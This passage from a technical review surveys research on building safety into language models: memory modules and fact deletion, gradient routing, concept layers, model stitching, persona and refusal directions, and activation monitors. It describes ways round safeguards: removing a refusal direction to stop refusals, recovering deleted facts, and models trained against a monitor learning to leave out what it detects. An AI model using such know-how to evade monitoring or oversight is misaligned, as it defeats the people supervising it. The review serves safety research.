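| Backbone only | 34.1 | 45.9 | 17.2 |
| Memory attached to the frozen backbone | 39.2 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Memory added to the finished backbone, then both trained | 40.3 | 48.7 | 14.2 |
| Both trained from the start | 39.6 | 46.7 | 15.6 |

The backbone alone was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and each model with memory was trained on 2.2 trillion in total. Attaching the memory achieved about four-fifths of the largest gain in specific knowledge. Training both parts from the start did worse than training the backbone first and then both together. However, the run that trained both from the start also had a peak learning rate one-fifth of that used to pretrain the backbone, so timing may not be the only reason it did worse.

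A control experiment helps explain these differences. Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic memory, an equally large set of extra weights that the backbone can use for any question. With the generic memory, the frozen backbone scored 34.7% on specific knowledge and the backbone that continued training scored 35.7%. That one-point difference accounts for nearly all the advantage of joint training over attachment, so most of the advantage came from a better backbone. The model trained jointly from the start scored only 33.8% with the generic memory. Fetching the right blocks instead added 5.8 points to its score, compared with about 4.5 for the other two models. Training with the memory from the start seems to have made the backbone rely on it more, without improving the overall result.

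Attaching this memory also took 1.1 trillion training tokens, as many as pretraining the backbone, whereas RETRO's retrofit needed a small fraction of its pretraining data. The method did work on other companies' models. With an attached memory, Qwen 2.5 0.5B's accuracy at giving the atomic numbers of elements rose from 53.4% to 90.4%, though its common-knowledge score fell by about two points.

Engram has no equally direct comparison. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* tested only joint training, while *When to Adapt* (2026) attached a similar memory to four layers of a frozen Qwen3-4B to specialize it in particular subjects. Joint training changed how the backbone developed. Activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of a comparison model without memory. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model normally spends several layers working out that a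 phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person, and a lookup saves it that work. A memory attached to a frozen backbone couldn't free those layers for anything else, because their weights no longer change.

### Tracing, correcting and deleting facts

A database of text lets an operator see which passages the model consulted. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that operators could delete private passages, or filter out ones that lead to toxic answers. They also warn that retrieval can worsen privacy, because the model can copy text from the database. They didn't test either kind of removal, and neither their experiments nor DeepSeek's tests of Engram measured effects on safety.

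Pouransari and colleagues report one preliminary test of deletion. When they blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank, a model with 410 million weights gave the correct atomic number 20% of the time, down from 70%. A sixteenth of the bank holds far more than atomic numbers, so deleting it would also remove a lot of harmless knowledge.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, designed their models so that facts could be edited and deleted. They used a language model to extract 54.6 million facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth, from Wikipedia, and put a database query before each fact in the training text. They left the retrieved answers out of the loss, so the model learned to write queries and use the answers but was not directly trained to predict the answers.

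Using the database, the paper's largest model, with 382 million weights, wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the claims. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 14.0%, and the much larger Llama 2 7B scored 34.0%.

To test deletion, the researchers used facts about 200 invented authors and removed the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen those facts, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer. The researchers started from an already trained Llama model with about one billion weights, so a developer may be able to keep new facts out of the weights without pretraining from scratch. This doesn't remove facts the model already knows.

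Deleting a fact from a model's database doesn't always stop the model from giving it as an answer. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) removed facts, including all their listed aliases, from databases used by the 382-million-weight model. Over 12,228 tests on these facts, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with retrieval off. With retrieval on, the rate was 0.7% for the original database and 13.6% for one that they had filled with similar entries. For example, after they deleted the capital of the United States, the model could still find Washington, D.C. listed as the government's seat.

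The 13.6% is more serious than it looks, because the model answered only about 33% of those questions correctly before any deletion. An operator could easily fix part of the problem by turning off the setting that made the software return the closest entry even when nothing in the database matched well. Thorough deletion would still require finding every entry that implies the fact.

Engram has a similar problem because it looks up exact wording, which can spread one fact over many phrases. *EngramEdit* (2026) handles this by updating the vectors for several wordings together. In tests of up to 5,000 successive corrections, the new facts remained available under different wordings and unrelated knowledge was largely unaffected. But an Engram table can't be read like a database. *User as Engram* (2026) compared ways of writing personal facts into the table. Storing a word's ordinary input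 vector never made the model recall the fact, so a developer has to calculate a vector that the backbone can use.

### Whether the backbone keeps its own copy

The main objection to these designs is that the backbone may learn the same facts as the memory, so that deleting them from the memory achieves little. Ordinary training does not prevent this. RETRO's weights are trained on the same text that its database contains, and with retrieval off it performed only slightly worse than an ordinary model. Its backbone had evidently learned nearly as much as it would have without a database.

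The table compares three other models with and without their memories. For the Apple model, "memory off" means using the generic memory.

| Model and test | Memory on, % | Memory off, % | Comparable model without memory, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 410 million weights, specific knowledge | 45.9 | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| Database model, 382 million weights, completing factual statements | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
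| Engram, 27 billion weights, trivia questions | 50.7 | about 15 | 48.8 |

Without its memory, the Apple backbone had as much knowledge as an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens, so the memory bank added knowledge without removing any from the backbone. Leaving answers out of the loss reduced what the database model memorized, but the model could still complete 38.5% of the statements without its database. Some of these are easy to guess from context, and a fact can appear in training text that the researchers hadn't marked.

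That 38.5% is hard to reconcile with the 0.11% in the audit by Raeesi and Roed. The two tests used different facts and scoring rules, but the audit may also have missed facts stored in the model's weights. Its software made the model more likely to query the database, and with retrieval off, the query returned "unknown". The model may have used that reply even when its weights held the answer. An attacker who blocked the queries, or trained the model to answer directly, might recover more.

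Engram shows the clearest separation, but the drop when its memory module is switched off probably overstates how many facts the memory holds. The backbone had never run without the module, so switching it off could disrupt the computation in other ways. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) shows that a backbone can depend heavily on a module whose contents matter little. Replacing the memory's contents with fixed random numbers before training barely affected image quality, raising an error score from 2.43 to 2.53. Switching off the whole module in a trained model ruined the images and raised the score to 115.

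General disruption can't explain all of the drop in the language model, because the model kept 81% to 93% of its performance on reading tests. Training another language model with random memory contents would show how much of the rest comes from stored facts. The reading scores also suggest that deletion is limited as a safety measure, since a model that has lost a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt.

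### Routing gradients into chosen weights

Gradient routing deals with duplication more directly, by controlling which weights learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The model computes its predictions as usual, but a mask blocks some of the gradients as they pass back through the network. The developer chooses a mask for each kind of training data.

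In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 into one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 into the other. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half contained almost no information about those digits.

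Cloud and colleagues block gradients partway through the network, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. SGTM, the method from Shilov and colleagues that reserves units for a risky subject, instead calculates all the gradients normally and then masks out those for the general weights whenever the text is risky.

A model with two inputs and four weights shows how this works:

$$\hat y=(w_1+w_3)\,x_1+(w_2+w_4)\,x_2.$$

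All weights start at zero, and the developer reserves $w_3$ and $w_4$ for risky text. An ordinary example has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, a risky one has $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and the correct output is 1 for both. The loss is $\tfrac12(\hat y-1)^2$.

On the risky example, $w_2$ and $w_4$ both have a gradient of −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary training raises each of them to 0.5, which makes the output correct. The ordinary example likewise raises $w_1$ and $w_3$ to 0.5. SGTM instead sets the gradient for $w_2$ to zero on the risky example, so $w_4$ alone has to grow to 1. On the ordinary example, it switches off the reserved weights, so $w_1$ alone has to reach 1. The developer then deletes $w_3$ and $w_4$.

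| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | Ordinary output after deletion | Risky output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SGTM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deletion halves both abilities in the ordinary model. In the SGTM model it removes the risky ability and leaves the other intact.

The example also shows why routing can work better than data filtering. Suppose a risky passage is left unlabelled. SGTM trains all the weights on unlabelled text, but $w_4$ already gives the right output, so the error is zero and $w_2$ learns nothing. A filtered model has no reserved weight that has learned the subject, so $w_2$ would learn from the passage.

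Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and found signs of it in a model with 303 million weights. They routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely linked to that position, although the researchers hadn't routed the gradients for those words.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish text lacked a label, SGTM removed the language more completely than filtering did, though the model's English was somewhat worse. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, and less of its effect leaked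 into the general weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That trend is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards.

In a more realistic test, SGTM removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, it removed more biology than filtering out biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM needed about 6% more compute to reach a given level of general knowledge.

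The researchers then retrained the models on biology to test whether the knowledge was really gone. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens to get back to the original level, the same as with the strict filter. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. This suggests that the general weights held little hidden knowledge of biology.

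All of these experiments removed knowledge or a language, and removing a bad disposition could be harder. Cloud and colleagues tested a simple case, an agent that learned to visit two kinds of square in a grid world. They routed the two behaviors into separate modules and could then steer the agent away from one kind of square by deleting the module for it, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. A tendency such as deception in a language model draws on many ordinary abilities, so it may be much harder to label and separate.

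### Building concepts into the model

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, builds in concepts instead of facts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts people can understand. In outline, the module rewrites an activation $h$ as

$$h\approx\sum_i c_i v_i+\epsilon,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $v_i$ is its vector, and $\epsilon$ is what Guide Labs' software documentation calls a small correction term. If the output layer works directly on this sum, each concept makes a separate contribution to a word's score. A developer can then see which concepts favored a word and set unwanted ones to zero.

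Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies this to harmful output from the company's Steerling-8B model. When a prompt led the model to write instructions for explosives, the developers identified the concepts behind the output and traced the output to particular training documents. They then suppressed those concepts while the model ran, without changing its weights.

Researchers can also fit a similar layer to a finished model, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that such methods look for concepts the model may never have learned. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and pushing the activations in two directions at once may not produce the sum of their separate effects. If the concept layer is part of the model during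 training, the model must learn to predict through it.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that a model trained this way could look interpretable without being so. Guide Labs appears to reward the model for producing concept scores that match human labels. The model could learn to produce those scores while basing its predictions on something else.

Guide Labs' own measurements partly address this objection. *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module supplies more than 84% of the contribution to each token on text held out from training. Up to 16% bypasses the module, which could be enough to change a few decisive words. The percentage also doesn't measure whether each concept matches its label. A concept labelled "chemistry" might also carry information about explosives, so suppressing the "explosives" concept would leave some of that information in use.

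Guide Labs compares Steerling's ability and training compute with those of other models, such as Llama 2 7B. To test whether building concepts in works better than adding them after training, researchers would need to train the same backbone with and without the concept module, then fit a concept layer to the version without it. They could suppress the same concepts in both versions and measure how much harmful output remained, including on prompts written to avoid those concepts.

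## Does a finished model already contain the representations that safety needs?

An attached monitor or adapter starts from what the frozen model's activations contain. If ordinary pretraining supplies the signals needed for safety, a developer can attach safety components to the finished model, but otherwise the developer has to change what the model learns.

A probe can be accurate even if it relies on information that the model never uses, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model already has the representations safety needs. Some researchers have therefore joined the first half of one model to the second half of another, to test whether the later layers can use the other model's activations. Others have tracked individual directions through pretraining to see when they form.

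### How model stitching works

Model stitching starts with two trained models, A and B. The software runs A on an input up to layer $l$, passes the activations through a small trained map $S$, and continues in B after layer $m$. Both models stay frozen, so only $S$ learns. Write $A_{\le l}$ for the first $l$ layers of A and $B_{>m}$ for the layers of B after layer $m$. The stitched model is

$$h(x)=B_{>m}\big(S(A_{\le l}(x))\big).$$

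The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. A more powerful map could learn the whole task itself, and then success would not be evidence about A.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They fitted the map by training the stitched model on its classification task. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, call this task loss matching and compare it with direct matching, which brings the mapped activations as close as possible to those that B would have produced itself:

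$$\text{task loss matching:}\;\min_S\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(h(x),y)\big],\qquad \text{direct matching:}\;\min_S\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert S(A_{\le l}(x))-B_{\le m}(x)\big\rVert.$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, which direct matching doesn't need. With either method, the stitching penalty is the loss of the stitched model minus the loss of B on its own:

$$\text{penalty}=\mathcal L(h)-\mathcal L(B).$$

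A penalty of zero means B's later layers work as well with A's activations as with B's own, and a negative penalty means they work better with A's.

The definition of the penalty comes from *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021). Bansal and colleagues stitched image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, and the error rate rose by at most about three percentage points. It rose by up to about five when one network had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. Using an untrained network as the first half gave a large penalty, especially at later layers, so the map alone doesn't explain the small penalties between trained networks. They conclude that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and call this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy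 families are alike.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each request is either harmful ($u=1$) or harmless ($u=-1$), and either long ($v=1$) or short ($v=-1$), with all four combinations equally common. Model A encodes a request as $(u,v)$ and model B encodes it as $(v,2u)$. B's later layers produce a refusal whenever the second number is positive.

Direct matching finds the map

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}v\\2u\end{pmatrix}.$$

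Model A represents a short harmful request as $(1,-1)$. The map turns this into $(-1,2)$, the same vector B would have produced, and B refuses. The stitched model makes the same decisions as B, so the penalty is zero even though the two models arrange the information differently.

If a model C that encodes only length, as $(v,0)$, replaces A, the best map can still reproduce B's first number but always outputs zero for the second. B then complies with every request and gets half of them wrong. In this case, the penalty of 50 percentage points correctly shows that C doesn't represent harmfulness.

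### Stitching language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They connected layer 3 of the smaller Pythia model to layer 4 of the larger one, layer 6 to layer 10 in GPT-2, and layer 20 to layer 33 in Gemma 2. For each pair they fitted two affine maps by direct matching, one in each direction, adding a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. The table gives the next-token loss on web text, where lower is better.

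| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to normal and say that the smaller model limits the result. That fits the GPT-2 result, where the stitched model did almost exactly as well as the small model alone. But the small Gemma model stitched into the large one did much worse than either. A loss of 2.36 is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing among about 27. An affine map between these models therefore loses a lot of information.

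The maps worked better for transferring probes between models. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the 70-million-weight Pythia model for eight classification tasks. They then mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's activation space and applied the probes without retraining them. On average, the probes were about as accurate as new ones trained on the larger model. A developer could in principle train a monitor on a small model and use it on a larger model in the same family.

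The researchers computed a steering vector for each of several European languages in one Gemma model, mapped it into the other, and used it to make that model answer in the language. The transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors computed directly in that model for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

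They also transferred whole sparse autoencoders from the small model to the large one. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the small model's autoencoder and mapped the result back. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the large model. In Gemma, such an autoencoder left up to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained. But in Pythia, training that started from a transferred autoencoder took 30% to 50% less compute to reach high accuracy than training from scratch.

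In GPT-2, features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while features that depend on meaning tended to transfer either very well or poorly. Harmfulness depends on meaning, so good average results across features don't guarantee that a harmfulness feature would transfer.

Each pair of models in the study came from one family and shared a tokenizer and training data, and the researchers fitted the maps only on general web text. A model pretrained for safety differs from an ordinary one in its training data. The study makes it plausible that the two would share many representations, but it didn't test such a pair.

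### How a stitch can succeed for the wrong reason

In the two-dimensional example, C failed because length and harmfulness were unrelated. Suppose instead that every harmful request in the data is long and every harmless one is short, so $u=v$. Both ways of fitting the map can then turn C's $(v,0)$ into $(v,2v)$, which equals $(v,2u)$ on this data. The penalty is zero, although C still encodes only length. For a short harmful request, the map produces $(-1,-2)$ and B complies.

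In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) created this situation with pictures of digits on colored backgrounds. One network learned to classify the images using only color, and another using only the shape of the digit. On images where color and digit always agreed, a model stitched from the two was more accurate than the digit network alone, so the networks were fully compatible by the usual test.

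The researchers then replaced the digits with plain colored images, which they fed through a color network and into the later layers of a network trained on gray digits. The stitched model matched each color to its assigned class 100% of the time, while the digit network scored 99% on its own task. Random noise also worked, as long as it came in well-separated clusters. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at the later layers.

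Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If A sorts inputs into clean groups, a simple map can often send each group to the region of B that produces the desired label, regardless of what the groups have in common. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around the clusters, as this explanation predicts. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map.

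Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already connected late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy, although such layers should do different jobs. Balogh and Jelasity had also compared layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. With task loss matching, only 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in another were most similar to themselves. With direct matching, all of them were.

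They trace the problem to activations that the receiving model never produces on its own. In the two-dimensional example, a map trained only on the final decision could turn a harmful request into $(0,100)$. B would refuse, so the stitch would look perfect, even though B has never produced an activation like that itself.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using direct matching. Clustering is also a weaker explanation for their results than for results on ten classes of digit, because a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens in varied text. But neither direct matching nor probes can separate properties that always occur together in the data. For example, a probe can score well without detecting harm if the harmful prompts in the test set are longer than the harmless ones or use different words.

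Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in A as the original. They then fit the map on these artificial images, using B's response to them as the target. If B treats an artificial image differently from the original, the fitted map will perform badly on real images. Model C would fail such a test because, unlike B, it can't distinguish a short harmful request from a short harmless one.

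The stricter test removed the misleading successes that Smith and colleagues had reported, but Athanasiadis and colleagues used only image classifiers. Text consists of separate tokens, so a researcher can't adjust a prompt as smoothly as an image. A simpler precaution for language models is to test on prompts where the usual cues of harmfulness are misleading, such as harmless questions about weapons and harmful requests in polite, ordinary words.

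### When persona directions form

Studies of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, give more direct evidence about safety. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 checkpoints that the developers of OLMo-3-7B released from throughout its training. The study looked for directions that represent evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), impoliteness and humor.

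To find the evil direction, they prompted the model with a description of a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, and then with a harmless version of Alex. A judge model kept only coherent answers that showed the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

They then added a scaled copy of $v$ to the activations while the model answered neutral questions and measured how much more strongly the model showed the trait.

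Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but humor could barely be steered even at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. They could still steer the finished assistant after all its post-training, though later vectors generally had more effect.

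During post-training, supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness vector. DPO then weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that evil vectors taken from before the 13-trillion-token point in its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. For evil, the trait that matters most to safety, the evidence that early directions survive post-training therefore comes mainly from one model.

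Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural stage to intervene, because these directions form then. The same evidence also supports attaching safety components after training. OLMo-3 developed the directions without any training aimed at them, and they remained usable in the finished model, where a probe could read them or a steering component could suppress them.

The vectors also show that a model can represent a trait it rarely acts on. In a comparison of methods for extracting the evil vector, the base model scored below 2 out of 100 for evil without steering. Adding the vectors raised its average score by 4 to 26 points, depending on the method and the type of prompt. So the model could already represent an evil character before anyone trained it not to act like one.

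### Refusal in base models

Refusal seems to develop differently from persona traits and moral concepts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also studied OLMo-3 checkpoints, and used differences in activations between moral and neutral text to find three directions that together represent moral content. The directions' cosine similarity to their final form was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later post-training did not rotate them further.

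A linear probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint. A perfect score so early in training suggests that the test texts were easy to tell apart, so the stability of the directions is more informative than the accuracy. Because of the rotation, a developer who fits a probe to a base model may need to refit it after fine-tuning.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the base model's activations on requests that the finished assistant refuses with its activations on requests that the assistant answers. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the assistant's refusal direction. This is above chance, since realistic random directions rarely exceeded 0.07 in a control. But the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so more pretraining wasn't making the two directions more similar.

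Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. When tested on the post-trained assistant, probes trained on the base model scored within four percentage points of probes trained on the assistant itself on all six test sets, and often scored slightly higher.

Refusal directions from the base model transferred much less well. The researchers removed a refusal direction from the assistant's activations on harmful requests, which should stop it from refusing, and added the direction on harmless requests, which should make it refuse. The table shows the percentage of requests the assistant refused.

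| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| The assistant itself | 1 | 100 |
| A version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36 | 98 |
| The base model | 95 | 8 |

However, base models do sometimes refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% of the harmful requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding a refusal direction from the chat model made the base model refuse more often, and removing that direction nearly eliminated refusals.

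Du and colleagues checked the same two model families and again found that refusal directions transferred poorly, which seems to contradict this result. They moved directions from the base model to the assistant, whereas Kissane and colleagues also moved them the other way. Both results would make sense if a base model's later layers can already produce a refusal when activations move in a particular direction, but harmful requests move them that way only weakly. Post-training would then mainly strengthen the link between harmful requests and that direction.

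That explanation may not apply to every model. The base model LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction didn't stop the refusals. Some of them were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. A keyword search counts these as refusals, although they don't show that the model refused because the request was harmful.

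LLaMA 1's training data also predates the release of ChatGPT, while the other two models trained on later data. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the newer models learned chat-style refusals from ChatGPT conversations posted online. If so, an ordinary base model has already had a small amount of unplanned safety training, and comparing it with a safety-pretrained model will understate the effect of safety data.

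In models of about 7 to 9 billion weights, ordinary pretraining seems to supply usable representations of moral content, truth and falsehood, and several character traits. The direction that controls refusal mostly forms after pretraining. These findings fit the case for attaching safety components to a finished model. It is less clear whether pretraining supplies representations of subtler concepts. For example, finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't show that a model represents its own attempts to mislead a user.

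### An experiment that would test both

Probes and stitches measure what a model represents, not what it will do. Stitching an ordinary model to a safety-pretrained one could test representation and disposition together. The two models would need the same architecture, tokenizer and amount of training, and the experiment would go as follows:

1. Fit a map in each direction by direct matching, on neutral text with no harmful requests or refusals.
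2. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the early layers of the ordinary model and the later layers of the safety-pretrained one.
3. Repeat this with the safety-pretrained model's early layers and the ordinary model's later layers.
4. Stitch two ordinary models trained from different random starts, to measure how much stitching alone changes behavior.

The map is fitted on neutral text because it could learn to refuse by itself if its training data included refusals. An affine map between layers 4,096 numbers wide has almost 17 million weights, far more than some successful safety adapters. However, a map fitted only on neutral text may be inaccurate for harmful requests, and the pair of ordinary models would help to reveal this.

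If a model that joined the ordinary model's early layers to the safety-pretrained model's later layers behaved safely, then ordinary pretraining would have supplied the necessary representations, and the disposition to behave safely would lie in the later layers. An attached component could plausibly provide that disposition.

If this combination behaved unsafely, the reverse combination would help to explain why. If the reverse combination behaved safely, that would mean the safety-pretrained model's early layers already produce activations that lead an ordinary model to behave safely. If both combinations behaved unsafely while the control pair worked normally, safe behavior would probably depend on early and late layers that had developed together. That would be the strongest evidence for joint training, because a component added to a frozen model would have to replace both.

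Models suitable for stitching already exist. SafeLM completed far fewer harmful prompts than its ordinary counterpart even before post-training, so a stitched model would have a clear difference to reproduce. Tice and colleagues trained similar pairs of larger models.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses linear probes to compare safety-pretrained models, but probes test only representation. The closest work on behavior is *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), which fed a base model's activations into the later layers of an aligned model derived from it, without a trained map. The aligned model's behavior moved back towards that of the base model. Those two models share the same pretraining run, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary model and a safety-pretrained one would behave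 when joined.

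## Should a monitor be attached or trained in?

A representation of harmfulness protects nobody until something reads it while the model is running. A monitor does that job, and developers can combine monitors with training in three ways:

- **Attached monitor:** a separate component reads the activations or text of a frozen model.
- **Trained-in verdicts:** the model learns to judge whether text is safe as part of learning to predict it.
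- **Training against a monitor:** the model gets a higher reward when a monitor finds less wrong with its output.

All three may use the same labels and even the same classifier, but they differ in which weights training changes and whether the model can influence the monitor's score.

### Where the gradient goes

The simplest attached monitor is a linear probe. It takes the activation $h$ from one layer and computes

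$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

Here $w$ holds one trained weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the text is harmful. The training data includes a label $y$, which is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The loss and its gradients are

$$L=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=(p-y)\,w.$$

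The gradient for the probe's weights $w$ improves the probe. The gradient for the activation $h$ gives the direction in which the activation would have to move to reduce the probe's loss. Joint training would pass this second gradient back into the backbone, but training an attached monitor doesn't use it. An attached probe therefore leaves the model unchanged, but it can't make a faint distinction in the activations any clearer.

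Trained-in verdicts do change the backbone. Suppose a document has segments $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and an outside classifier has given each one a verdict $v_i$. The model learns to predict both:

$$J_{\text{verdict}}=\sum_i\big[\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid \text{earlier text})+\log\pi_\theta(v_i\mid s_i,\text{earlier text})\big].$$

The classifier sets the verdicts before training begins, so the model cannot change them. The model can raise the second term only by predicting the verdicts better. This favors activations that separate safe from unsafe text, so training can sharpen the signal.

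Training against a monitor has a different objective. Let $z$ be the model's written reasoning, $a$ its answer, $R$ the reward for the task and $M$ the monitor's score, with higher scores for worse behavior:

$$J_{\text{penalty}}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)-\beta M(z,a)\big].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The model now writes the text that determines the score $M$, so it can lower $M$ either by behaving better or by behaving the same way and leaving out whatever the monitor responds to. Both count equally in this objective, so training can make the score a less reliable measure of behavior.

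### Monitors on frozen models

Krishna and colleagues compared linear probes with other monitors while testing their safety adapters. The table gives some of their AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Unsafe requests, Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe answers, Qwen2.5-7B | False summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | False summaries, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, asked for a judgment | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
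| Small separate classifier | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Separate fine-tuned copy of the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Qwen did little better than chance when asked whether an answer was unsafe, but a probe on its activations scored 0.90. The activations contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly. The probe also matched a fine-tuned copy of the whole model on unsafe requests, and running the copy doubles the computation.

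False summaries were harder to detect. On Mistral, the probe scored 0.62, while the best adapter reached 0.90 from the same activations. Either the activations contained the information in a form that a single weighted sum can't extract, or the adapter computed some of it. A probe that works well on dangerous requests may not be adequate for other kinds of harm.

Companies already rely on this approach. Google, for example, uses probes on its public Gemini models. *Monitoring concepts*, a list of recent papers, includes an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on making safety classifiers cheaper by reusing a model's representations.

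Monitors that read activations have become more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

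Anthropic has therefore developed tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, learns to describe an activation in words. The other, $U$, learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to reduce the error, which in simplified form is

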